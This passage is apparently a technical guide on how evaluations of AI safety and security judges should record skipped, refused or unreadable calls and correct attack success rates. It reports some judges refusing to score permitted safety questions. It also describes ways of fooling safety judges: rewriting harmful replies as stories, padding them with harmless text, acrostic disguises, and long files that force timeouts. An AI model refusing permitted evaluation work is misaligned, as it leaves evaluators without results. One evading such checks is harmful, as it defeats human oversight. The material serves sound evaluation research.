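An evaluation should record a skipped call as a missing result. Counting it as a "no" penalizes the judge for a case it never assessed, and leaving it out without saying so can make the judge look better than it is. A report should give the share of calls that returned a verdict, the reasons the others were skipped, and the best and worst scores that the missing verdicts would allow.

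### How code turns a skip into a "no"

A call may be skipped because of a timeout, a rate limit or a refusal. The model may also reach its output limit before it states a verdict, or the account may run out of money. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges, and two of them stopped partway through a task when the account balance reached zero.

Formatting problems can cause many skipped calls. In an early test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the software couldn't read about 24% of one judge's verdicts, though it read almost all of the other's. The paper attributes this to a bug in generating the output. When the researchers made the judges answer in a fixed structure, at least 99.8% of the verdicts were readable.

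A fixed output structure doesn't guarantee an answer. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that some judges returned correctly formatted JSON with nothing in it. These empty outputs are harder to notice than unreadable ones because the parser raises no error.

This short Python function would turn both a timeout and an empty answer into a "safe" verdict:

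```python
def is_vulnerable(case):
    try:
        answer = ask_judge(case)
    except Exception:
        return False                        # a timeout becomes "safe"
    return answer.get("vulnerable", False)  # so does an empty answer
```

A programmer might write it this way so that one failed call doesn't crash a long run. A safer version returns no verdict and a reason:

```python
def get_verdict(case):
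    try:
        answer = ask_judge(case)
    except Exception as error:
        return None, type(error).__name__
    value = answer.get("vulnerable")
    if isinstance(value, bool):
        return value, None
    return None, "unreadable"
```

Python treats `None` as false in an `if` statement, so code that checks `if not verdict` would still count a skipped call as a "no".

Unreadable outputs can also distort results from judges that give graded scores. If a judge rates attacks from 1 to 10 and the parser returns 1 whenever it finds no number, every unreadable output counts as a failed attack. Thinking Machines' documentation page *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError* describes a similar rule in the lab's model-training tools. When a grader can't produce a score, for example because the judge's response is unreadable, the software records a failure with a reward of 0. It stores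 the error in a separate field, so a team can still find these cases.

Software can also fill a gap with an earlier answer. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) studied groups of models that revise their estimates over many turns. If a model's request kept failing, its previous estimate was kept. In a repeated-run test, this would copy the judge's last verdict and make the judge look more consistent, though it may be reasonable in a group discussion. Failures were common enough to matter, since 23 of the 135 original trials on a judging task produced no usable data and the researchers left them out.

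A quick check of the totals can expose some of these errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports such a case, in which the judge appeared to return 190 "CORRECT" verdicts and no "INCORRECT" ones for a very small model. The parser had searched for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". A security parser that searches for "safe" would misread "unsafe" in the same way. Thousands of judge calls with no skips are also a reason to check the raw outputs.

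### Skipped calls and uncertain answers

A judge that answers "uncertain" has assessed the case, but a call that times out produces no assessment. In *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025), the judge could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" when asked whether a reply was harmful. It chose "Uncertain" for at most 1% of replies in any category. Human reviewers found that 90% of those replies were successful attacks. Treating "Uncertain" as "No" would have missed these attacks, so the researchers added them to the attack success rate.

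Medicine has a similar distinction. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of ankle examinations, describes three kinds of inconclusive result. An uninterpretable result means the patient couldn't undergo the test properly. An intermediate result makes disease more likely but isn't conclusive, and an indeterminate result leaves the probability unchanged. A judge's timeout resembles an uninterpretable result, and a verdict of "uncertain" resembles the other two.

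*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, cites a rule from Shinkins and colleagues for presenting such results. Valid inconclusive results belong in the main table, next to the positive and negative ones. Failed tests and missing values go in a separate table, and both tables show how many patients had the disease. For a judge, this means giving "uncertain" its own row in the table of verdicts, listing skipped calls in a separate table, and splitting both tables by the correct answer.

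Refusals also need care, because the target model and the judge can both refuse. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a provider's safety filter sometimes blocked the target before it wrote anything. They counted these cases as refusals by the target, which makes sense because the attacker got no harmful reply. But if the filter blocks the judge, it is still unknown whether the attack worked. The software should therefore record which call the filter blocked.

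### One set of results, three possible scores

Suppose a judge assesses 50 vulnerable fixtures and 50 safe ones, once each, and skips 20 of them. It can't answer "uncertain", so one table is enough:

| | Vulnerable fixtures | Safe fixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answered "vulnerable" | 31 | 2 |
| Judge answered "safe" | 3 | 44 |
| Judge call skipped | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Coverage is 80%, and the scores depend on what happens to the other 20 calls:

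| Treatment of the skips | Precision | Recall | Share of fixtures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "safe" | 31/33 = 94% | 31/50 = 62% | 33/100 = 33% |
| Left out | 31/33 = 94% | 31/34 = 91% | 33/80 = 41% |
| Counted as "vulnerable" | 47/53 = 89% | 47/50 = 94% | 53/100 = 53% |

Precision is the same in the first two rows because it uses only the positive verdicts, and neither treatment adds any. A team that watches only precision would not notice that its code had turned 20 skips into "safe" verdicts. Recall differs by 29 points between those rows because the first counts 16 vulnerabilities as misses even though the judge never assessed them.

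Recall calculated without the skipped calls is correct for the fixtures that the judge answered. It is correct for the whole set only if the judge would also have caught about 91% of the skipped vulnerabilities, and the results don't show that it would.

The missing verdicts do limit how high or low the score could be. If $TP$ is the number of vulnerable fixtures that the judge flagged, $s_v$ is the number of vulnerable fixtures that it skipped, and $V$ is the total number of vulnerable fixtures, then

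$$\frac{TP}{V} \;\le\; \text{recall} \;\le\; \frac{TP + s_v}{V}$$

In the example, recall must lie between 62% and 94%. The 32-point width of this range equals the share of vulnerable fixtures that the judge skipped.

Precision has a range too. With $FP$ false positives and $s_s$ skipped safe fixtures,

$$\frac{TP}{TP + FP + s_s} \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; \frac{TP + s_v}{TP + s_v + FP}$$

This gives a range of 84% to 96%. At the lower end, the judge would have missed all 16 skipped vulnerabilities and flagged all four skipped safe fixtures. At the upper end, it would have got all 20 right.

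These ranges cover only the uncertainty from missing verdicts, not the uncertainty from choosing these 100 fixtures or the chance that another run would produce different verdicts. A team that needs a narrower range has to get more verdicts from the judge.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same choice. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness*, which covers CT scans of the heart's arteries, calls excluding unclear results the least preferred method, because it can make the test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with a row for unclear results, and a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose". It counts an unclear result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. Applying this rule to the skips in the example gives a recall of 62% and a precision of 84%, the lower end of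 both ranges.

Intention to diagnose prevents a judge from raising its score by skipping hard cases. But it is too harsh as an estimate of the judge's accuracy, because it assumes every missing verdict would have been wrong. A report can give it as the worst case, next to the score on answered fixtures.

Published studies often leave out how they handled missing data. The STARD guidelines for reporting studies of diagnostic tests cover this, but *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* found that 76% of the studies it examined reported it inadequately.

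### Why answered cases may differ from skipped ones

In the example, the judge answered 92% of the safe fixtures but only 68% of the vulnerable ones. If skips were equally likely in both groups, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Perhaps the vulnerable code was in longer files, which took the judge past its time limit. If the judge would have caught only eight of the 16 vulnerabilities it skipped, its recall on all 50 would be 78% (39/50), compared with 91% on those it answered.

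Harmful material can have the same effect as long files. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked judges which of two passages from a collection of medical research on COVID-19 better answered a question. A Claude Sonnet judge refused 25% of its calls and gave unreadable output in another 22%, while most of the other judges refused none. The researchers point out that the missing verdicts are not a random sample, because verdicts on the most sensitive topics are the most likely to be missing.

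A judge can also refuse because of the question, regardless of the answer. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which evaluated a Brazilian Portuguese language model, the Claude judge refused to score any answers to two of the six safety questions. Every model lost the same two questions, so the models could still be compared fairly on the other four. But the researchers originally reported a safety score without stating that it covered only four questions. They then revised the report to show the number of scored answers alongside each result and a count of the judge's refusals.

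If refusals depend on the reply, leaving them out can even reverse a comparison between target models. Suppose a judge is always right when it answers but refuses to assess the most graphic replies:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Truly successful attacks | 40 | 30 |
| Successful attacks that the judge skipped | 20 | 5 |
| Success rate with skips left out | 20/80 = 25% | 25/95 = 26% |
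| Possible success rate, given the skips | 20% to 40% | 25% to 30% |

Target A is the less safe model, but it looks slightly safer because it produced more replies that the judge refused to assess. Counting skips as failed attacks would make it look safer still, with an attack success rate of 20% against the other model's 25%. The overlapping ranges correctly show that the two models can't be ranked from these results.

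*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) handles skipped calls in two different ways. In one analysis, it counts Claude's refusals to judge as unsuccessful attacks. In another, it does not report Claude Opus 5's accuracy because the model declined to judge part of the sample. In that second analysis, Claude Opus 5 marked 5% of replies as jailbroken, while human labelers marked 46%.

Comparing two judges only on the fixtures that both answered removes one source of unfairness, because both are judging the same fixtures. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this comparison and also report a second figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. The second figure is needed because the fixtures that both judges answered may be the easy ones.

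A small number of skips does much less harm. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) logged outputs without a readable score and then excluded them. Exclusion was reasonable because fewer than 3% of each judge's outputs failed, and each kind of failure was about equally common across the conditions compared. For a share calculated over all calls, such as the attack success rate, skipping 3% leaves a range of possible values only three percentage points wide. Recall can still suffer if nearly all of the skips are vulnerable fixtures, so the team should check coverage in each group.

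### What skips do to agreement scores

Counting skipped calls as "safe" can make a judge look either more or less consistent than it is. A fixture that times out in all five runs gets five "safe" verdicts and looks perfectly stable, though the judge never assessed it. The judge can also appear split three to two on a fixture when all three of its actual verdicts were "vulnerable" and the other two calls timed out.

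Both could have happened in the earlier example of 20 fixtures and five runs. The judge flagged one vulnerable fixture in three of the five runs and never flagged another. If the seven apparent "safe" verdicts on these two fixtures were really timeouts, coverage is 93% and the agreement scores have to be recalculated.

Krippendorff's alpha can do this without filling the gaps. It uses only fixtures with at least two verdicts, since a single verdict can't agree or disagree with anything. If $m_i$ is the number of verdicts on fixture $i$ and $r_i$ of them are positive, the observed disagreement is

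$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{2r_i(m_i - r_i)}{m_i - 1}$$

where $n$ is the total number of verdicts on those fixtures. Dividing by $m_i - 1$ gives each fixture a weight in proportion to its number of verdicts. Otherwise a fixture with five verdicts, which has ten pairs, would count more than three times as much as one with three verdicts, which has three pairs.

In the example, the fixture with five timeouts drops out and the one with two timeouts keeps its three matching verdicts. That leaves 93 verdicts, of which 52 are "vulnerable" and 41 are "safe". Only the two safe fixtures that the judge flagged in two of five runs show any disagreement, and each contributes 2×2×3/4, or 3, to the sum:

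$$D_o = \frac{3 + 3}{93} = 0.065 \qquad D_e = \frac{2 \times 52 \times 41}{93 \times 92} = 0.498 \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.065}{0.498} = 0.87$$

Alpha was 0.82 with the timeouts counted as "safe". The two errors had opposite effects on alpha. Counting timeouts as "safe" would have raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 if only the five timeouts had occurred, and lowered it from 0.88 to 0.82 if only the two timeouts had occurred.

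The share of unanimous fixtures also changes, from 17 of 20 to 17 of 19, because one fixture has no verdicts to compare. One of the 17 is unanimous over only three verdicts, which is weaker evidence of stability than five. A report should therefore state how many fixtures had a complete set of verdicts (here 18) and how many had fewer than two (here one).

Alpha can be calculated when verdicts are missing, but it doesn't correct for bias in which ones are missing. If the judge tends to time out on borderline code because it reasons about it for longer, the remaining verdicts will come mostly from clear cases and alpha will be too high. Depending on what the seven missing verdicts would have been, mean pairwise agreement over the 20 fixtures could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.94.

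Bellibatlu and colleagues note that if "skipped" counted as a third kind of verdict, a judge that refused every call would agree with itself perfectly. They leave refusals out of their agreement score but count unreadable output as a disagreement, because they reason that the model did finish its response. This rule mixes formatting errors with inconsistent verdicts. A judge that writes the same badly formatted answer in two runs has a formatting problem, but its verdict may not have changed. Reporting coverage separately from agreement distinguishes the two problems.

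The pattern of skips is also worth reporting. Suppose coverage is 80% over five runs of 100 fixtures. If skips occur at random, nearly every fixture will get at least one verdict. If the judge skips the same 20 fixtures every time, the team won't learn how it performs on them, however many runs they make. It is also useful to report the share of fixtures that the judge answered in some runs and refused in others, because agreement scores based only on verdicts cannot detect this inconsistency.

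### Retries and logs

Retrying a failed call is often sensible, provided that the team sets the rules before the test. Kumarappan and Mujoo allowed up to five retries after an API error, with a wait that started at one second and grew each time. The right response depends on the cause:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or rate limit | The request returns an error | Retry a fixed number of times, with growing waits |
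| Refusal | The provider returns a refusal code | Record the first refusal, even if a retry succeeds |
| Exhausted budget | The program never sent the call | Finish the run later with the same judge |
| Output limit reached | The response stops before the verdict | Raise the limit and test the judge again from the start |
| Unreadable output | The parser finds no permitted verdict | Check the stored output and correct any parser error |

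Providers use different codes for refusals. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Anthropic's service returns `refusal`, services that follow OpenAI's format return `content_filter`, and Google's returns `SAFETY` or `RECITATION`. Software that recognises only one provider's codes would report no refusals from the other providers' models.

A retry should send the original input in a new conversation, because a follow-up such as a reminder to answer only YES or NO is not an identical repeat.

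Retries remove random failures but leave systematic ones. Suppose a judge can never process 10 of 100 fixtures and has a 10% chance of failing on each call for the other 90. With a single attempt, it would skip about 19 fixtures, nine of them by chance. With two retries, the chance failures almost disappear and about 10 skips remain, nearly all on fixtures the judge can't process. Coverage improves, but the remaining skips are much less like a random sample, so leaving them out is harder to justify. A report should give coverage before and after retries.

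For each skipped call, the log should store the cause, the number of attempts, the input length and the fixture's correct answer. For the example with 100 fixtures, a report might read: "The judge returned verdicts on 34 of 50 vulnerable fixtures and 46 of 50 safe ones. Of the 20 skips, 13 were timeouts and seven were refusals, after two retries each. Recall was 91% on answered fixtures and between 62% and 94% on the full set. Precision was 94% on answered fixtures and between 84% and 96% on the full set."

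A log of skipped calls will not show some incomplete assessments. Kumarappan and Mujoo limited their judge's input to 2,000 characters. If a judge receives only the start of a long reply and rates it harmless, the call returns a usable verdict, even though the rest of the reply may contain harmful text. The log should therefore also mark truncated inputs.

### How evaluation tools record skips

Some security tools already count skips separately from verdicts, though the distinction can be lost later in the process. Garak's *Reporting* describes a separate count of "nones", outputs that the scanner could not score, which are excluded from the total used to calculate the score. If the scanner can't score any output for a particular attack goal, the report shows 0/0 and the number of nones, so the result doesn't look like a perfect defence. According to the documentation, such a result is a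 sign that the target never gave a usable response. A failed judge call should have its own label, because the target may have given a usable response.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon, labels each attack as "breached", "defended" or "errored". Strands Agents' *Reading the report* explains that an errored attack counts as neither a breach nor a defence and is left out of the attack success rate. In one version of the sample report, four of six attacks succeed, a rate of 66.7%. In another, one of those four ends in an error, and the report gives the rate as three of five, or 60%, with "1 errored excluded". Depending on the missing result, the rate over all six attacks could be 50% or 66.7%.

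The number of exclusions is easy to see in that report, but other parts of the toolkit are less clear. Each result's `passed` field is always true for an errored attack, so a program that reads it would count the error as a successful defence. According to the documentation, users should read `state` instead. The summary for each test case can also hide an error. In the second sample report, one case has a defended attack and an errored one, and its overall result is "ok". In the first report, the attack that errored in the second had succeeded, and the same case was a "BREACH".

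According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the toolkit retries calls that the provider rejects for arriving too fast. If a judge call fails for any other reason, the toolkit does not retry it and records the attack as errored.

The *Scoring Policy* of Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates a verdict, an error during scoring, and an "unscored" result, which means that scoring finished without a verdict. If the output of a built-in judge is unreadable, Inspect records it as unscored, with the reason `grader_failed`, and doesn't retry. In an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unreadable judge output, the accuracy is 1/2, and Inspect lists the unscored result separately.

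The summary can lose that separation when a team repeats the test. By default, Inspect averages the repeats of each case before it counts unscored cases. A case with one correct result and one unscored result gets a score of 1.0, and the summary doesn't count it as unscored. The original entries remain in the log, so a team has to count the unscored results there to know its coverage.

Another default affects tests of the judge itself. Inspect attributes an unreadable output to the model that produced it, and if that is the model under evaluation, the built-in scorers that look for a fixed answer format mark the output as incorrect. So if a team runs its judge on fixtures as the model under evaluation, these scorers would count unreadable verdicts as wrong answers. To keep them separate, the team could write its own scorer using the function that Inspect's *Custom Scorers* provides for returning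 an unscored result with a reason.

Retries in Inspect can also change which replies the judge assesses. If a judge call fails with an error and the team has turned on retries for whole cases, Inspect may query the target model again. If harmful replies cause these failures, the retry may replace a harmful reply with a milder one that the judge can assess. Storing the replies first and retrying only the judge avoids this.

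### Blocking or allowing after a skip

A working system has to do something with a case even if the judge returns no verdict. It can allow the code or message through, block it, or pass it to a person. This choice should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake, and it should not change what the log records. For the 100 fixtures in the example, the options would have these results:

| Action after a skip | Vulnerable code allowed | Safe code blocked | Cases sent to a person |
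|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 19 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 |
| Block | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0 |
| Ask a person | 3 of 50, plus any the person misses | 2 of 50, plus any the person wrongly blocks | 20 |

If the system allows skipped cases, it catches 31 of the 50 vulnerabilities. That recall of 62% is the right figure for the system as a whole, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. If the system blocks skipped cases, its recall is 94%, even though the judge is no better at finding vulnerabilities. A report can give figures for both the judge and the system if it makes clear which is which.

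When pain or swelling prevented an examination, the ankle review counted the patient as injured, which is the equivalent of blocking, because a clinician would become more suspicious then. The same reasoning may apply to a judge that refuses to assess a reply because it contains harmful material.

Asking a person is the safest choice when there are few skips. Developers at Tencent needed 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, and at that rate reviewing 20 cases would take between three and seven hours. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* also recommends handing a code review to a person when several AI agents fail to resolve a serious problem. In the company's test, the review ran out of rounds with seven serious findings still open. Without a separate check, the software could not distinguish this from a review that had finished successfully.

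Letting skipped cases through is riskier when an attacker controls the input. An attacker who learns that very long files make the judge time out could hide a vulnerability in one, and the system would let the file through without the judge assessing it.

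## Can a judge be consistent and still wrong?

A judge can return the same wrong verdict in every run, and rerunning it will never reveal the mistake. In the example of 20 fixtures and five runs, the judge gave unanimous verdicts on 17 fixtures but was wrong on two of them. It never flagged one vulnerable fixture and always flagged a safe one. Such errors can be found only by comparing the verdicts with correct answers, which people sometimes disagree about.

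### Errors that never flip

Of the 100 verdicts in the example, 16 were wrong. Six came from the three fixtures with mixed verdicts, and ten came from the two fixtures that the judge always got wrong. A team that investigated only the mixed verdicts would miss most of the errors.

Self-agreement does set an upper limit on accuracy. When two runs disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts must be at least half the share of disagreeing pairs. If $P_a$ is the mean pairwise agreement, then

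$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1 - P_a}{2} = \frac{1 + P_a}{2}$$

The example judge has a pairwise agreement of 0.91, so its accuracy can't exceed 95.5%. Its actual accuracy is 84%. There is no matching lower limit. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same item could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Kappa is undefined for a judge that always returns "safe", because observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined kappa at least looks odd in a report. A judge that flagged all files longer than 200 lines and no others would look excellent, with a kappa of exactly 1 on any set that contained both long and short files. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but this judge's verdicts match across runs because it always applies the same bad rule.

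### Consistent judges compared with human ratings

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges chose the better of two answers. Because the order of the answers shouldn't affect that choice, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the first and second positions. For 16 of the judges, they also measured test-retest reliability, meaning each judge's agreement with itself over three to five runs.

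Two judges had a reliability above 0.95 but a strong preference for one position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, but its choices were 19 points away from an even split. If it never declared a tie, it chose its favored position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away from an even split. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B chose the right answer only 64.5% of the time.

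Consistent judges are not always biased. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference for either position and matched 95.6% of the JudgeBench answers. A security judge that grades one reply at a time can't prefer the first of two, though it may have some other fixed preference, such as for a polite tone. The test covered general subjects, including mathematics and coding, but not whether an attack had succeeded or a piece of code was vulnerable.

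A judge's good score on one set of questions is a poor predictor of its score on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa against the correct labels on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 expert-labeled comparisons, but 20th on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues also warn against judging accuracy by the share of verdicts that match human labels. On MT-Bench, the judges matched 79% to 85% of the labels, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its match rate. The researchers attribute this gap to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie), chance agreement is one third, so a match rate of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The match rates leave out comparisons that the experts called ties. If the kappas include them, as seems likely, ties would explain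 much of the gap. On RewardBench, where every comparison has one preferred answer, the average gap was 10 points, close to what chance alone would produce. Kappa is still the better figure to report, but a team should calculate kappa and the match rate on the same fixtures.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast, using two small models that run on an ordinary computer. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

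| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. It also scored answers 23 points too high on average, and more runs would only repeat that error. The nine people agreed unusually closely (an average correlation of 0.97), so their disagreements can't explain the judges' poor results. However, both judges are far weaker than current models, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how a modern judge would perform.

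### Is repeated agreement a sign of a right answer?

Repeated agreement is some evidence that a verdict is right. In the 20-fixture example, 88% of the verdicts on unanimous fixtures were correct, compared with 60% on the mixed ones.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts correctness on exam questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question they were assigned. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the 50 answers agreed, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

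On the science questions, agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less (82% on average, against 89%) but was right slightly more often (52% against 48%).

Each participant wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) therefore points out that the results for one question come from different prompts, not from repeats of one fixed call. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 science questions, using dated model versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1 was again the more consistent model, but both models were right 48% of the time.

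The 48% error rate was on some of the hardest available exam questions, so it doesn't apply to a judge that reads code or chatbot replies. The comparison between the two models is more relevant. If a team switches to a new judge and sees fewer flips, it can't assume that more of the verdicts are right.

### Safety judges checked by people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested safety judges on replies that four open-weight models gave to 100 harmful requests, using five attack methods. One judge first flagged replies as harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of these. (The paper's introduction gives 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642.) The labelers considered 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper swaps the corresponding percentages. The judge's precision on these replies was therefore only 22%.

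The researchers then gave a balanced selection of 2,746 replies to four other judges, all small models trained for safety work. Many of the results were close to 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for a positive verdict didn't solve the problem, because some judges' scores hardly distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones.

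The comparison with a coin toss applies only to this difficult selection of replies. People labeled only the replies that the first judge had flagged as harmful, so the test left out most plain refusals, which other judges would probably have classified correctly. The test also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But the flagged replies determine a reported attack success rate, and most of the flags in this collection were wrong.

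Agreement between different judges did not ensure that their verdicts were correct. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. When three judges all misjudged a reply, the fourth's accuracy could be as low as 17%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, its accuracy on those replies would have been about the same as on the rest. The judges evidently shared some weaknesses, so a second judge that agrees with the first may be making the same mistake.

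### When only the style changes

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used 100 replies, half of them labeled harmful by a majority of three people. They had a language model rewrite each reply as a list of bullet points, a news report or a story without changing its meaning. A person who labeled the rewritten replies agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so a good judge should have kept nearly all of its verdicts.

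The story style caused the most trouble:

| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original (of 50) | Harmful replies missed, as a story | False alarms, original (of 50) | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. With only 50 harmful replies, chance could explain a change of one or two, but not the HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses.

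The judges ran at temperature 0, so a repeated-run test on either version would probably have found few changed verdicts. The problem appears only when the judges see the same content in another form. Changes meant to deceive a judge did more damage than the story style, which wasn't designed to do so. When the researchers added harmless text around the harmful content, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, judged every harmful reply safe.

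The HarmBench classifier was right on 83% of the original replies in Eiras and colleagues' test, but it did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This is probably because Eiras and colleagues included ordinary safe replies, while the other test used only replies that had already triggered a judge. A judge's accuracy figure means little without a description of the replies it was tested on.

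### When another model supplies the answers

Human labels are expensive, so some studies use a second language model as the reference. Erez and colleagues did this when they compared Garak's built-in evaluators with an LLM judge. They collected about 23,000 replies and first measured how often the two methods disagreed. Across 25 attack categories, the disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% ("Continuation") to 97% ("Misleading"). It exceeded the researchers' threshold of 5% in 22 categories and exceeded 50% in six.

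Most of Garak's evaluators are fixed rules, which always give the same verdict on the same reply but can still be wrong. When Garak's evaluator and the LLM judge disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, and the researchers used GPT-5.2's verdicts to decide which. In the "Misleading" category, Garak's evaluator matched GPT-5.2 on 2% of replies, while the LLM judge matched it on 94%.

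GPT-5.2 makes mistakes as well. In the sample of 200 replies that a person checked, it counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones. Seven of the ten false positives involved encoded text or control codes, where it tended to treat a partial result as a complete one. A judge that made the same mistake would have scored well in those categories, so their accuracy figures are the least reliable. A few wrong reference labels make little difference in categories where the disagreement is 97%.

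In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used several language models to label 37,660 replies to Chinese requests, and three safety experts audited a sample. The researchers then tested seven safety judges against these labels. On requests that they had disguised in various ways, no judge had both the highest recall and the fewest false positives. Hiding the request in an acrostic lowered the recall of all seven, which is another sign that judges share weaknesses. A team that compares two judges' verdicts on disguised attacks may therefore find complete agreement because both judges have the same weakness.

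### Attacks that keep trying

Some automated attacks generate many replies to the same request and count it as a success if the judge flags any of them. Every extra reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the target always refuses, the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of its replies, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

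| Share of harmless replies that the judge flags | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would seem very good in an ordinary test. But if an attack made hundreds of attempts and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would probably mark at least one refusal as a success, and the attack would appear to have broken a model that never complied. Real errors are not fully independent, since a target may repeat nearly the same refusal hundreds of times, so the chance of a false success would usually be lower.

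Rerunning the judge on the flagged reply doesn't help much. A consistent judge will flag it again, because the search has selected a reply that this judge misclassifies. This selection is stronger when the judge's scores guide the attack's next attempt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an attack that could make up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. According to human labelers, replies also didn't become consistently more harmful as several of the attacks progressed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

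Any attack success rate should appear with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature and counted a request as successful if their judge marked at least one reply as a success. The success rate was 83%, compared with 31% for a single try in an earlier study that used the same requests and model but a different judge. The increase is probably part real compliance and part judge error, but the totals don't show how much is due to each.

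### Correcting a reported rate for known errors

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true attack success rate from the reported one. This takes two figures: recall, and specificity, which is the share of truly negative cases that the judge marks negative. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity. The judge flags a share $r$ of the successful attacks and a share $1 - s$ of the failed ones, so the rate it reports is

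$$p = r\theta + (1 - s)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a judge with a recall of 85% and a specificity of 88% reports a success rate of 30%:

$$\theta = \frac{0.30 + 0.88 - 1}{0.85 + 0.88 - 1} = \frac{0.18}{0.73} \approx 25\%$$

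Out of 1,000 attacks, about 247 would be real successes. The judge would correctly flag 210 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 753 failures, for a total of 300 reported successes.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate:

| True success rate | 0% | 10% | 25% | 44% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate this judge reports, on average | 12% | 19% | 30% | 44% | 63% | 78% |

The judge makes a well-defended model look weaker than it is and a very weak model look stronger. It would report that 12% of attacks succeeded against a model that resisted all of them.

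The earlier correction, which used precision and recall, gives the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen formula if precision and recall come from the same mix of cases as the evaluation. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses recall and specificity, which don't necessarily change with the mix, so it is easier to apply to a fixture set in which half of the attacks succeed.

#### How certain the corrected rate is

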